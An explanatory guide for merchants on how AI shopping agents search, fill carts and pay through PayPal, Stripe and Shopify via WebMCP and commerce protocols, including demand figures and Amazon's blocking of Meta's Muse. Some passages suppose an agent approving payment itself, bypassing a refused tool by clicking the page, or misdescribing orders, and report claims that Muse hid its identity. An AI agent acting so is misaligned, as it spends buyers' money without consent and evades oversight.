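Merchants on some shop platforms can skip most of this setup. PayPal's *Agentic commerce services overview* lists Wix, Cymbio, Shopware and Commerce (the parent of BigCommerce) as partners that can connect a merchant's product listings.

BigCommerce's version of Store Sync is an app that shares the merchant's whole catalog with PayPal, including prices, stock and reviews, and sends orders back to BigCommerce (Capetola, 2026, *Agentic Commerce, Unlocked*). The merchant still ships the goods and remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale. The app is for merchants in the United States who use PayPal or Braintree and sell in an eligible product category. On UltraCart, a merchant with PayPal connected only has to select which storefronts to include, then save. Products not assigned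 to one of those storefronts won't appear.

Both companies describe purchases inside an AI assistant's chat, and neither mentions WebMCP. BigCommerce released its app four months before PayPal's announcement. A merchant on a partner platform should therefore ask whether the platform loads a version of PayPal's SDK that includes the WebMCP tools, since the merchant may not be able to change the script.

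### The SDK and WebMCP access

The PayPal JavaScript SDK already handles the payment button on many shops' pages. PayPal's *Reference* for version 6 describes how a page creates a payment session and supplies functions for the SDK to run at each stage. A minimal version looks like this:

```js
const session = sdkInstance.createPayPalOneTimePaymentSession({
  onApprove: async ({ orderId }) => {
    await captureOnServer(orderId);   // the shop's own function
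  },
  onCancel: () => showCart()          // buyer closed PayPal
});
```

PayPal doesn't appear to have published an equivalent for WebMCP. In its September post it gives no code, no setting that turns the feature on and no tool names. Until PayPal publishes guidance on the SDK, a merchant needs its account manager to answer several questions before it can plan the work:

- Which version of the SDK has the tools, and does an existing shop have to upgrade?
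- What are the tools called, and do any of the names clash with the shop's own tools?
- Which pages have to load the SDK? Many shops load it only where there is a payment button.
- Do the tools read the shop's live stock and prices, or the copy of the catalog that PayPal downloads once a day?
- Do the tools use the three cart endpoints, or the cart in the shop's own pages?
- Does PayPal provide the browser's origin trial token, or does the merchant have to register?

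The questions about data matter most in judging whether a setup is sound. PayPal hasn't explained how the WebMCP tools connect to the catalog and the endpoints, which it designed for assistants that never open the shop's website.

### Testing and early faults

PayPal provides example requests for the cart endpoints as a collection for Postman, a program for testing web APIs. A merchant can use them before it has WebMCP access. The merchant should test an ordinary purchase, and also what happens when a mug sells out while it's in the cart, when a price changes, and when the shop doesn't deliver to the buyer's address.

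Most early faults are likely to come from the catalog and the totals. Many of those below are in PayPal's own troubleshooting lists:

| What goes wrong | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent offers a sold-out product | PayPal's copy of the catalog is old | Check stock again when creating the cart; ask for more frequent downloads |
| The price rises between search and cart | The catalog is old, or a sale has ended | Return a pricing issue and let the buyer decide |
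| The agent picks the wrong colour or size | Titles don't include the option, or every version links to the same page | Name the option in the title and link to the exact version |
| Colours appear as unrelated products | Their rows have different group IDs | Use one group ID for all of them |
| A product is missing | A required field is empty, so PayPal skipped the row | Fill in the field and compare the number of products in the file and the catalog |
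| The agent can't buy a product | One of the two eligibility fields is missing or `false` | Set both to `true` |
| The catalog stops updating | The file's name or location changed | Always save it in the same place |
| Payment fails after the buyer approves | The cart and the PayPal order have different totals | Update the order after every change to the cart |

Missing products are the easiest of these to overlook, because PayPal skips a faulty row without rejecting the rest of the file. The upload can appear to have worked even though agents can't find some of the shop's products.

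Once PayPal has enabled WebMCP, the merchant should repeat the purchase with an agent in a supported browser and check that PayPal's window opens when a tool starts the checkout. Browsers often block pop-up windows that open without a click, and PayPal hasn't explained how its tools handle this.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a buyer asks a browser agent for two blue mugs from a shop that has PayPal's WebMCP tools. PayPal has described the sequence only in outline, so the payment steps here also draw on its SDK reference and assume that a WebMCP checkout uses the same payment session as an ordinary one.

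1. **Search.** The agent opens the shop and calls the search tool, which returns matching mugs with their prices and availability. The agent knows what the buyer has asked for, and perhaps much more from earlier conversations, but it only needs to send the shop the search terms. It can't see products that the tool doesn't return.

2. **Select.** The agent picks the blue mug. If the shop has clear product options, the agent can identify the exact version. If the buyer had only asked for "a mug", the agent would have to choose a colour or ask.

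3. **Fill the cart.** The agent adds two mugs. The shop holds the cart and calculates the cost. The agent can change what is in the cart but can't set the price, as long as the shop's server takes prices from its own records and ignores any that arrive with the request.

4. **Start checkout.** The shop's server creates a PayPal order for the total and receives an order ID. The ID refers to the order and isn't permission to take money. In PayPal's design the agent's work ends here, and it has handled no card number or PayPal password.

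5. **Sign in.** The buyer takes over and signs in to PayPal, which holds the login details and the buyer's saved cards and bank accounts. The shop doesn't receive them.

6. **Review and approve.** The buyer chooses or confirms a funding source, such as a card, then checks the order and approves it. If the buyer changes the delivery address at this point, the SDK can notify the shop, which updates the shipping cost or refuses the address.

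7. **Collect the payment.** PayPal returns the order ID and an ID for the payer to the shop's page, and the shop's server captures the payment. The buyer's approval alone doesn't complete the sale, so the shop shouldn't ship the mugs until the capture has succeeded. If the buyer closes PayPal's window instead, the shop takes no payment and can show the cart again.

The handoff between steps 4 and 5 is the main safeguard, but PayPal has said little about how it enforces this handoff. If the buyer is already signed in to PayPal in the same browser, it isn't clear what would stop the agent from choosing a card and pressing the approval button. PayPal says the buyer signs in, but not whether they must log in again for each purchase.

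By default, the last button in PayPal's window is labeled "Pay Now". If the merchant sets `commit` to `false`, the label changes to "Continue" and another confirmation step follows. Shops often put that step on their own page, where the agent may be able to press the final button. A shop that wants the buyer's approval to be the last action should keep the default.

### How the same purchase works inside a chat

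Approval works differently in Store Sync's original route, and a merchant on Store Sync may receive orders through both routes. PayPal's *Agentic shopping API overview* diagrams a purchase made entirely in an assistant's chat. The buyer chooses a product, and the agent sends PayPal the product's ID with an access token. PayPal sends the shop the item, the delivery address and the payment source. The shop returns the shipping options and the total, and PayPal passes the cart to the agent with some information about the buyer's wallet. The agent then tells the buyer the total, the address and the last digits of the card, and asks whether to go ahead.

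If the buyer agrees, the agent tells PayPal to complete the payment, again sending the access token. PayPal calls the shop's checkout endpoint, and the shop completes the order. The diagram leaves out how the agent gets the token and what limits it has.

In the chat, the agent tells PayPal that the buyer has consented, while in the WebMCP purchase the buyer tells PayPal directly. An agent that misunderstood the buyer or described the order wrongly could do more damage in the chat, because the buyer wouldn't have a PayPal review screen to check. Merchants would benefit from recording which route each order took, in case a customer later disputes the order.

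### When Agent Ready is enough

PayPal says merchants can use Agent Ready, its payments-only service, alone or with Store Sync. Using it alone suits merchants whose products agents can already find another way. These merchants don't have to build the cart endpoints, but they don't get the WebMCP tools.

It's less clear who can use it today. On its marketing page, PayPal's *AI Agent Ready*, the company tells merchants, "If you already accept PayPal, you are agent ready." At the launch in 2025, PayPal promised the service to millions of existing merchants with no extra technical work, and said it would cover agents that automate a browser as well as chat assistants. But in its June 2026 documentation, PayPal describes Agent Ready as a service for Braintree merchants, and both of the integrations there need some setup:

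- **For ChatGPT**, the buyer authorises PayPal as the payment method. The merchant's ChatGPT app receives a token that lets it charge the buyer through Braintree. This suits merchants who are building such an app or want ChatGPT's shopping feature to show their products.
- **For Google's AI Mode and Gemini**, the buyer pays with Google Wallet. Google issues a token that works once, and the merchant processes it through Braintree. This suits Braintree merchants who already accept Google Pay.

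The documentation is better for planning because it describes integrations that a developer can build. A merchant with PayPal buttons but no Braintree account should ask PayPal what Agent Ready would do for the shop.

Merchants can't use Store Sync to sell downloads or subscriptions, or to sell outside the United States. PayPal's *Overview* of Agent Ready doesn't list the same restrictions, but the service may not cover every such sale. Merchants abroad may soon have another option. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reported on 22 September that PayPal and Meta were working together to let people shop and pay at PayPal merchants worldwide through Meta's Muse agents.

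## How Stripe and Shopify let agents work the payment page

PayPal's tools take an agent as far as the PayPal sign-in, and the buyer does the rest. Stripe and Shopify let the agent continue on the payment page, where it can fill in the buyer's details and, once the buyer has agreed, complete the purchase. The buyer may never press the button that places the order, so the merchant needs other evidence that the buyer approved it.

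### What an agent does on Stripe Checkout

When a buyer moves on from the cart to pay in a shop that uses Stripe Checkout, the shop's server sends Stripe the items and prices, and Stripe opens a payment page for that order. The page collects an email address, a delivery address if the order needs shipping, and a payment. In the mug shop, the order already contains two blue mugs, so the agent only has to supply the buyer's details, pick a shipping method and pay.

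A form like this can still slow down an agent that clicks through it, because the address fields may change with the country and the total may change with the shipping method. On its product page, Stripe describes the design in Mecozzi and Kaliski's post as giving agents "structured paths to purchase instead of pages designed for humans".

Stripe doesn't name the tools on that product page or list what they accept and return. A developer can find out by opening a Checkout page in Stripe's test mode, in a browser with WebMCP switched on, and calling `getTools()`. It's worth checking:

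- whether any tool takes a card number as input, since the number would then pass through the agent;
- whether the total that the agent receives includes tax and shipping;
- whether a tool submits the payment and, if so, whether it has `consequentialHint`, the mark for actions that are hard to reverse;
- what the agent receives when the buyer's bank wants the buyer to confirm the payment.

Stripe maintains the tools, so it can change them without any work by the merchant. A merchant's automated tests should read the list of tools each time instead of relying on fixed names.

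In Stripe's general description of agent purchases, the customer approves the transaction and the agent then completes it. Some agents send the customer to the business's website instead. Checkout with WebMCP probably follows the first pattern, since Stripe says it is meant to help browser agents complete the checkout. A merchant shouldn't assume that the buyer has seen the payment page, or any terms and delivery notes on it.

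Stripe also offers a version of Checkout that merchants embed in their own pages. Merchants who use it should test it separately and check whether its frame needs the `allow="tools"` attribute.

### Paying without the buyer's own card number

The simplest way for an agent to pay is to paste in the buyer's card number. But Kaliski points out that a raw card number has no enforceable limits. The buyer has to trust whoever receives it to charge the right amount.

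Stripe's alternative uses Link, its wallet for storing cards and bank accounts. Hill, in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, describes how an agent gets money from it:

1. The buyer connects the agent to their Link account through OAuth, a standard way of giving an app limited access without sharing a password.
2. The agent sends Link a spend request that explains the purchase, for instance $32.40 for two mugs.
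3. The buyer gets a notification, then reviews and approves the request on the web or in Link's app.
4. Link gives the agent either a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token, which is a digital permission to charge the buyer within set limits.
5. The agent uses the card or token to pay.

A one-time card gives the agent a card number that isn't the buyer's own and stops working after the purchase. Developers can also limit either credential by amount, currency and merchant.

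Because the amount is limited, the agent should wait for the shop's final total, with tax and shipping, before it sends the request. If the buyer approves $32.40, the limit is set to exactly that amount, and the shop then adds $3.00 for gift wrapping, the payment will fail.

How closely the buyer reviews each order depends on the settings. When Stripe launched the agent wallet, Hill wrote that buyers had to review every request, but that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when agents could act without further approval. On its website, Link offers users a choice between approving the amount of each purchase and approving a budget for the agent. A buyer who has approved a budget may never have looked at the order the shop receives.

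Stripe announced that US consumers can connect Link to Meta's personal agent, Muse, which asks them to approve each transaction total in the chat. At the more than 1 million businesses that accept Link, Muse pays with the method the buyer has saved there. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. In both cases the buyer approves a total, so they could still approve a mug in the wrong colour if the agent describes the order badly.

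Instead of entering card details in a form, an agent can pass a Shared Payment Token to the seller, whose server then requests payment from Stripe. Stripe checks the request against the token's limits on seller, amount and time. In a demonstration, Kaliski created a token backed by a Visa card that let one seller charge up to $25 within 30 days. Stripe refused the seller's $50 charge, but the charge went through when Kaliski lowered it. The seller still received the card's brand, last four digits and credit type, which it could use in its own fraud checks.

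Stripe enforces these limits outside the agent, so they hold even if the agent misreads a price or lands on a lookalike shop. They don't prevent it from buying an orange T-shirt instead of the purple one if both cost the same.

Agents pay with tokens mainly over direct connections to sellers, not on payment pages in a browser. In Stripe's *Monetize your Model Context Protocol (MCP) server*, an agent calls a tool on the seller's server, receives a payment link and pays with a token. If a person opens the same link in a browser, the server redirects them to an ordinary checkout page. Sellers can also accept tokens through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a set of standard checkout messages that Stripe built with OpenAI.

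For a merchant, the choice of route determines which payment methods to expect:

| Payment method | What the agent holds | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank account saved in Link | Access to the wallet, but no card number | Payment pages that accept Link, which can include Stripe Checkout |
| One-time card | A temporary card number | Ordinary card forms, with or without WebMCP |
| Shared Payment Token | A token with limits on seller, amount and time | Direct connections to the seller's server |

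A merchant that uses Stripe Checkout for its WebMCP tools should therefore plan for Link and one-time cards, and shouldn't count on Shared Payment Tokens to protect those purchases.

### Telling a buyer's agent from a hostile bot

Payment pages sometimes show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or button meant to distinguish people from software. It can stop a shopping agent even when a real customer has sent it. Stripe reports that browser agents using WebMCP on Checkout complete the process without a CAPTCHA 98% of the time.

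The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because Stripe gives no sample size, list of agents or comparison with agents that click through the same page. It also doesn't measure how many purchases succeed, since a bank can decline a card without a CAPTCHA appearing. Taken at face value, it means about 20 in every 1,000 agent checkouts would still run into a CAPTCHA, so the agent needs a way to bring the buyer back.

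WebMCP is probably only one reason for the low rate. A hostile bot could call the same tools, so Stripe must still decide which visitors to trust. That may be easier with agents it works with, such as Muse.

That decision is difficult because good and bad bots can look alike. A bot buying mugs for a customer and a bot testing which stolen card numbers still work may both fill in a form faster than a person could, and both may run in a browser on a remote server. If the shop's defences are too strict, it turns away real orders, and if they're too loose, it pays for the fraud through disputes and refunds.

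*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) gives three reasons why agents get blocked: security rules, being mistaken for scrapers (programs that copy a site's content), and a deliberate decision by the company. Walmart wanted orders from Meta's agent, Muse, but was turning it away at a human-verification button, according to *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (McSaveney, 2026). A Walmart spokesperson said the blocks weren't intentional. Amazon began blocking Muse on purpose on 21 September. It complained that Meta hadn't told it the agent was coming, and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details.

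One partial solution is for agents to identify themselves. Shopify tells agent developers to use Web Bot Auth, which signs web requests so that a site can verify which agent sent them. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* adds that an agent's access and rate limits depend on how it identifies itself. This gives developers a reason to sign their requests, and the signatures give the shop someone to contact when an agent misbehaves.

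A signature identifies the agent but not the person using it. If thousands of people share one agent and one of them commits fraud, a shop that can only see the agent has to block everyone or no one. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, counts this among 14 problems with AI agents and argues that nearly all of them burden websites (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Sites can now use a Hashed User ID, a scrambled identifier for each account behind a shared agent, to act against one account without affecting the others.

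No standard has been settled yet. Rijo reports that a new coalition, whose members are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Meta and several other companies are also working on a common way for authorised agents to interact with websites, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026).

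Better identification wouldn't catch a thief who uses a well-known agent with a stolen card. To detect this kind of fraud, Stripe relies on its Radar system, which looks at signals such as how often an agent makes transactions and how it behaves. When a seller accepts a Shared Payment Token through Stripe, Radar can also pass on the likelihood that the card is stolen or that someone is testing card numbers, according to Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite*.

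Stripe's low CAPTCHA rate applies only to its own page. If the merchant's bot protection shows a CAPTCHA on the home page or in the cart, the agent won't reach Checkout. Merchants should test the whole route from the home page through Checkout with a real agent, and ask their security provider which agents it lets through.

### Shopify's storefront tools

Shopify runs both the storefront and the checkout for its merchants, so it can offer tools for the whole purchase. It started with the storefront. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) is dated 5 August and describes the tools as already live, although it gives an effective date of 21 August. Merchants with Liquid storefronts had nothing to install. Hydrogen, Shopify's toolkit for building custom storefronts, at first had the tools only in a preview but now includes them in its 2026-10 release, so merchants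 on older versions need to update.

ChatGPT could use the tools almost immediately. Search Engine Journal reported that on 25 August OpenAI added a feature called Site tools to the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. Eligible users could have ChatGPT use a Shopify merchant's own tools to search the catalog and fill a cart.

Shopify's *Web MCP tools* lists a dozen tools for the storefront stage. In the mug shop, an agent could call `search_catalog` to find mugs with their prices and availability, then `get_product` to see which colours are in stock. It could call `show_variant` to show the buyer the page with the blue mug selected. It could also call `ask_business` to get answers about returns, shipping and opening hours from the shop's own question-answering service or its published policies.

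`create_cart` helps prevent mistakes by adding items only if the cart is empty. If the cart already holds a teapot, the tool returns the cart unchanged. To add the two mugs, the agent then has to call `update_cart` with both the teapot and the mugs, because `update_cart` replaces the whole cart, as PayPal's update request does.

This could cause trouble if the buyer is shopping in the same tab. If the buyer adds a bowl after the agent last read the cart, the agent's list won't include it, and a simple replacement would delete it. Shopify's tool detects that the cart has changed, leaves it unchanged and returns the current contents, so the agent can try again with the bowl included. Merchants who write their own tools would benefit from copying this check.

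When the cart is ready, `proceed_to_checkout` makes sure that it isn't empty and takes the buyer to the payment page.

### Shopify's checkout tools and the buyer's confirmation

Until late September, the agent's tools ended there. On 28 September, Shopify added tools to the checkout itself:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `get_checkout` | Reads the current checkout, or the receipt after the order |
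| `update_checkout` | Replaces contact details, delivery choices, discount codes, extra required fields and payment |
| `complete_checkout` | Places the order after the buyer confirms it |
| `navigate_checkout` | Moves between the steps of a three-page checkout |
| `navigate_to_storefront` | Leaves the checkout and returns to the shop |

The first three return a checkout object, a structured record of the order in the format of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for purchases by agents. Its status is `incomplete` if something is missing, `ready_for_complete` if the agent can place the order, and `requires_escalation` if the buyer has to step in. An agent doesn't get this structured signal when it clicks through a page made for people.

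For the two mugs, the agent would read the checkout, then send the buyer's email address, delivery address and shipping choice. Shopify checks these details with the same rules it applies to a person's entries, and the buyer sees the changes on the page. The agent can also fill in unusual fields that a shipment needs, such as the personal customs code for parcels to South Korea.

The agent can't change the items at this stage, because Shopify's `update_checkout` ignores any the agent sends. McSaveney reports that it also can't type in a new card number. It can pay with a card the buyer has already saved in Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, or enter a guest's billing address and leave the buyer to choose a payment method.

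Shopify requires the agent to show the buyer the current order and total and get permission before calling `complete_checkout` to place the order. The buyer therefore confirms the order in the conversation with the agent, and not necessarily on Shopify's page.

A call to `complete_checkout` is weaker evidence of consent than an approval on PayPal's own screen, because the call looks the same whether or not the buyer said yes. Shopify's rule is an instruction to the agent's developer, so the shop depends on the agent to ask the buyer, describe the order correctly and understand the answer. Shop Pay adds some protection because the buyer may have to log in, but a login doesn't show that they checked this order.

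The buyer must always complete some steps in the same tab, including 3D Secure, in which a bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment, and anything required at checkout by an app the merchant has added. The agent then has to fetch the list of tools again and call `get_checkout` to see what has changed. Shopify also tells agents not to bypass a tool by operating the page's controls themselves. Without that rule, an agent could click the button after its tool call was refused.

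### Lessons from Shopify's rollout

In Shopify's December account, Yoav Weiss describes three ways for an agent to buy from a shop. It can call the merchant's servers, show parts of the merchant's checkout inside its own app, or work alongside the buyer on the real site, which Weiss calls co-browsing. Shopify supports all three but considers co-browsing particularly important because it lets merchants keep their branding and relationship with the customer.

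The buyer may not be watching during co-browsing. Weiss notes that the browser may run in the cloud and the agent may do most of the work in the background until it needs the buyer's attention. In that case, a delivery warning on the checkout page reaches the buyer only if the agent passes it on.

Shopify's documentation also shows that browser support is still unfinished. In Chrome 153, an agent has to send its input to `executeTool()` as JSON text, and the call fails if it sends a JavaScript object. Chrome planned to accept objects from version 155 and phase out the text form. An agent that handles only one format could fail even when the shop's tools work, so a merchant who sees this error should check the browser version before looking for a fault in the shop.

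An agent can also fail by keeping the storefront's list of tools after it reaches the checkout. Some checkouts have no tools at all:

- purchases by business customers through Shopify's B2B checkout;
- checkouts embedded in another page or built into a mobile app;
- orders that include goods from another shop;
- draft orders, changes to existing orders and requests for outstanding payment.

The agent should hand these over to the buyer. A merchant that sells mainly through them won't gain much from the checkout tools, even if agents can fill its carts.

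A shop's design can also hinder an agent. Shopify's cart tools trigger the same features as a click, so if adding a mug normally opens a panel of suggested extras, it will do so for the agent. McSaveney warns that agents may ignore or get stuck on newsletter pop-ups, prize wheels and age checks. Merchants can remove the pop-ups and prize wheels from the path to checkout, but an age check may be legally required, so it should stay and make clear that the buyer is needed.

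Merchants have little say over whether to take part. A Hydrogen shop can turn off the storefront tools by setting `webMcp` to `false`, but in October McSaveney found no way in Shopify's documentation to turn off the checkout tools. A Shopify merchant may already be receiving agent orders without having chosen to, and its returns and dispute procedures should cover customers who say the agent bought the wrong thing.

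Shopify asks the least work of merchants, while PayPal keeps the clearest approval step. The three designs compare as follows:

| | PayPal | Stripe | Shopify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages covered | The storefront, up to the PayPal sign-in | The Stripe Checkout payment page | The storefront and most standard checkouts |
| What the agent can do | Search, choose products, fill the cart and start the checkout | Complete the checkout, for example with Link or a one-time card | Search, fill the cart, enter details and place the order |
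| Where the buyer confirms | In PayPal, after signing in | In Link or the agent's chat when paying with Link's agent wallet; otherwise it depends on the agent | In the agent's conversation, with some payment steps on the checkout page |
| What the merchant must install | Store Sync and the PayPal JavaScript SDK, with WebMCP access from PayPal | Stripe Checkout, which has WebMCP built in | Nothing for Liquid storefronts; the 2026-10 release for Hydrogen |

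## Choosing between tools on the page, a direct connection and neither

PayPal, Stripe and Shopify use WebMCP to help an agent on a web page. A merchant can also let agents order through its own servers, or a payment company's, without opening the shop's website, or it can block agents altogether.

For most small merchants, tools on the page are the safest place to start, and a direct connection is worth adding when a shop platform or payment company handles most of the setup. Blocking agents mainly suits shops so well known that customers will come anyway. Merchants can also combine these options. Store Sync already gives them both tools on the page and a direct connection, and a shop can allow some agents while blocking others.

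### How the two commerce protocols work

A direct connection requires the agent and the shop to use the same format for carts, totals and payments. Two open standards provide one. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the first, as Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* explains. Google introduced the second, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), on 11 January 2026 with the backing of more than 20 companies, according to Universal Commerce Protocol Blog (2026). Stripe also backs UCP.

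For a merchant's purposes, the protocols work in much the same way. The agent calls the merchant's server, or one that a company such as Stripe runs for the merchant, and the assistant shows the buyer the order. Stripe describes how a card payment works under UCP. If the mug shop took payments this way, an order for two mugs would go like this:

1. The agent sends the shop's server the product, the quantity and the buyer's details.
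2. The shop returns the total, $32.40, and the payment methods it accepts.
3. The assistant asks the buyer for a card and for approval.
4. The agent sends the card details to Stripe and gets back a Shared Payment Token limited to that shop and amount.
5. The agent sends the token to the shop, which charges it and confirms the order.

The buyer opens the shop's website only if something needs their attention. According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the shop then returns the status `requires_escalation` with a link, and the agent sends the buyer to the shop's checkout. Shopify's WebMCP checkout tools use the same status, so an agent developer who has handled it for one can reuse much of that work for the other.

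Shopify's Embedded Checkout Protocol is a middle option that lets an assistant show the merchant's real checkout inside the assistant's own app. The buyer sees the merchant's payment page but none of the pages before it. An agent can't use Shopify's WebMCP tools in an embedded checkout, so the buyer may have to do more by hand.

### How the options compare

| | Tools on the page | Direct connection | Blocking agents |
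|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | None; the agent must already be at the shop | Better, if the assistant receives the catalog | None through agents that shop on the site |
| Brand and customer relationship | The buyer can see the merchant's pages | The assistant decides most of what the buyer sees | Fully in the merchant's hands |
| Development work | From nothing (Shopify) to moderate | Moderate to heavy, unless another company hosts it | Bot protection and clear terms of use |
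| Dependence on one assistant | Low in principle, high today | High, since each assistant has its own terms | None |
| Purchases with no person present | Poor fit | Better fit | Not possible |

Discovery is the strongest reason to build a direct connection. An assistant that has the mug shop's catalog can suggest the blue mug to someone who has never heard of the shop, which WebMCP can't do. Kessler (2026), writing for a marketing agency after Shopify's August rollout, complained that most coverage had skipped this point. A merchant whose main problem is that shoppers don't find it should therefore work on the catalog first.

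The merchant gives up some control in exchange. On its own page, the mug shop chooses the photographs, the delivery notes and what to recommend next. In a chat, the assistant might show the mug beside three cheaper ones. The merchant still learns who the customer is, because Shopify's UCP checkout requires an email address or phone number. It can also receive the buyer's marketing choices, recorded separately for email and text messages. A shop that relies on newsletters for repeat sales should check that its agent orders include consent to email marketing.

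The amount of work depends mostly on the shop platform. A merchant writing its own WebMCP tools can often reuse functions that its pages already have. A direct connection requires endpoints much like the three for Store Sync. Stripe can host the UCP checkout instead, but before the first sale the merchant has to start an agreement with each agent company, and the agent's operator has to approve it. This lets the merchant choose which agents can buy from it, but it excludes agents whose companies don't yet have an agreement.

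WebMCP should make a merchant less dependent on any one assistant, because every browser agent can call the same tools. Few agents do so yet, and the clearest example of one that does is the browser in the ChatGPT desktop app. Search Engine Journal points out that commerce platforms, infrastructure providers and agent companies help shape the interface, so the site's owner may not control it alone. Still, if ChatGPT stopped using the tools, the shop's pages would keep working for people and for agents that click. A merchant that had built a connection for a single assistant would lose much more if that assistant stopped using it.

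A direct connection helps most when no person is present for the purchase. Suppose a café wants an agent to reorder paper cups whenever stock runs low. A server can take that order at any hour, but WebMCP needs an open page. The DropTimes' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support* reported that Google doesn't support WebMCP in browsers running without a visible window, although tools may work in some of them.

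With a direct connection, the café's owner must still give permission in advance, for example by approving a budget, and the supplier's server may require a person to step in. Mistakes can also go unnoticed for longer. Shopify requires agents to send a unique key when they complete a UCP order, so that an agent can retry after a lost connection without buying the cups twice. Any merchant that builds its own endpoint should also require such a key.

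### Will checkout pages disappear?

Shopify argues that agents should work on the page because merchants can keep their branding and customer relationships there, and form new ones. The agent saves the buyer some effort, but the buyer is still shopping at the mug shop. Shopify has an interest in this view because it sells storefronts, but it leaves the choice of route to users.

Stripe's president, Will Gaybrick, said on the a16z Show that checkout pages "will just go away" once agents do the buying, according to Shopifreaks' *Stripe president Will Gaybrick says checkout pages will go away* (23 August 2026). He argued that a shopper should be able to finish a purchase from the product page, and he expects that "machines will want to buy from other machines".

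A checkout form mainly collects an address and a card number, and a wallet such as Link already holds both. Once an agent can supply them, most of the form is unnecessary. But the shop still has to work out shipping and tax, confirm that the mugs are in stock and get the buyer's agreement, even if those steps move to a product page, a wallet or a chat.

Gaybrick's prediction still includes the merchant's product page, so the disagreement with Shopify is narrower than it first seems. Stripe published its account of WebMCP in Checkout a month later, so it is clearly still investing in the page. Gaybrick also conceded that agent shopping hasn't had a breakout moment yet, and named Link and Shopify's Shop Pay as the nearest things to one.

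Merchants can act before settling this question. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) argues that waiting for one protocol to win may be merchants' biggest mistake, because there probably won't be a single winner. That is sensible advice for large retailers, but a small shop can reasonably leave the choice to its platform and keep its product data accurate enough to work with any protocol.

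### How much demand there is

Many shoppers say they are interested in agents, but there is very little public evidence of agents actually buying things. The best-known survey comes from PayPal and Commerce, two companies that sell this technology. Logica Research questioned 3,000 online shoppers for them in March and April 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. All were adults who had bought something online in the previous month. Commerce's *Two-Thirds of Consumers Are Ready to Try Agentic Shopping* (2026), published on 23 June, gives these results:

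| | US | UK | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in trying an agentic shopping tool | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Already use AI tools when shopping | 28% | 21% | 20% |
| Want AI to help with online shopping in some way in future | 81% | 70% | 79% |

The second row is the closest to actual behaviour, but even that includes people who only ask a chatbot for product recommendations. Respondents in all three countries mainly wanted help with research and comparison, and were less interested in help at the checkout. British shoppers ranked purchase confirmation as the feature most likely to make them use an agent. Better technology won't change the most common reason for resisting AI in the United States, which was that people enjoy shopping (49%).

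These answers suit PayPal's design, in which the agent searches and the buyer approves the payment. PayPal helped to commission the survey, so a merchant might want a second source. *Consumer demand for AI shopping is forming fast* (Checkout.com, 2026), which also comes from a payment company, found similar caution in June: 24% of consumers said they would never delegate purchases to AI, and 27% trusted no organisation to run a shopping agent.

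Using AI for research is more common. In a March 2026 survey of 5,241 people in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, almost half of online shoppers used AI before buying (PYMNTS, *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*, 2026). Most of those who did presumably made the purchase themselves.

Data on visits to shops show a similar trend. Ecommerce Guide, citing Adobe Analytics, reports that AI-referred visits to US retail sites were up 127% on a year earlier in August 2026 and 71% in September. Growth has slowed sharply from a peak of 4,700%, as usually happens when a very small number gets bigger. Adobe counts visits, including those by people who clicked a link in a chatbot's answer, so its figures don't measure sales by agents. There doesn't seem to be any reliable public figure for those sales.

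Chrome's status site measures how often pages use WebMCP. The only figure in circulation, from Web Platform DX's *navigator.modelContext*, is 0.000% of page loads after rounding, or fewer than 5 in a million. That figure almost certainly predates Chrome's trial and Shopify's rollout, because the entry uses the interface's old name and lists no browser as supporting it. Use must be higher now, given the millions of tool registrations in Chrome's trial.

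Even a current figure would be weak evidence about shopping. Chromium's *UseCounter Wiki* explains that Chrome divides the number of page loads that use a feature by the number of all page loads. A Shopify page that offers tools could count as using the feature even if no agent ever calls them. The data also underrepresent places where users have turned off Chrome's usage reports, such as large companies.

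A merchant can't yet forecast its agent sales from public data, but it can learn more from its own records of how many agents visit, how many call a tool, and how many of those visits end in a paid order that the customer keeps. Until those numbers are larger, it makes sense to prefer the routes that cost little to set up.

### Amazon's case for blocking agents

Amazon, by contrast, tries to keep out agents it hasn't authorised. Customers who sent Meta's agent, Muse, to Amazon's store in September saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking the conditions of use the customers had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported the block, which began on the evening of 20 September in the United States. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

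Amazon mainly argues that a business should be able to decide whether to take part. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to be listed. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data. Amazon objects, too, that Muse bypasses its personalised pages, so customers see products that don't reflect their own history.

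Meta had already addressed the point about login details when it launched Muse. It said Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because these go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Meta didn't respond to reporters' questions about the block.

The complaint about identification is fair, since any shop needs to know who is responsible for software that places orders. The complaint about personalisation has more to do with Amazon's business. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when AI does the buying.

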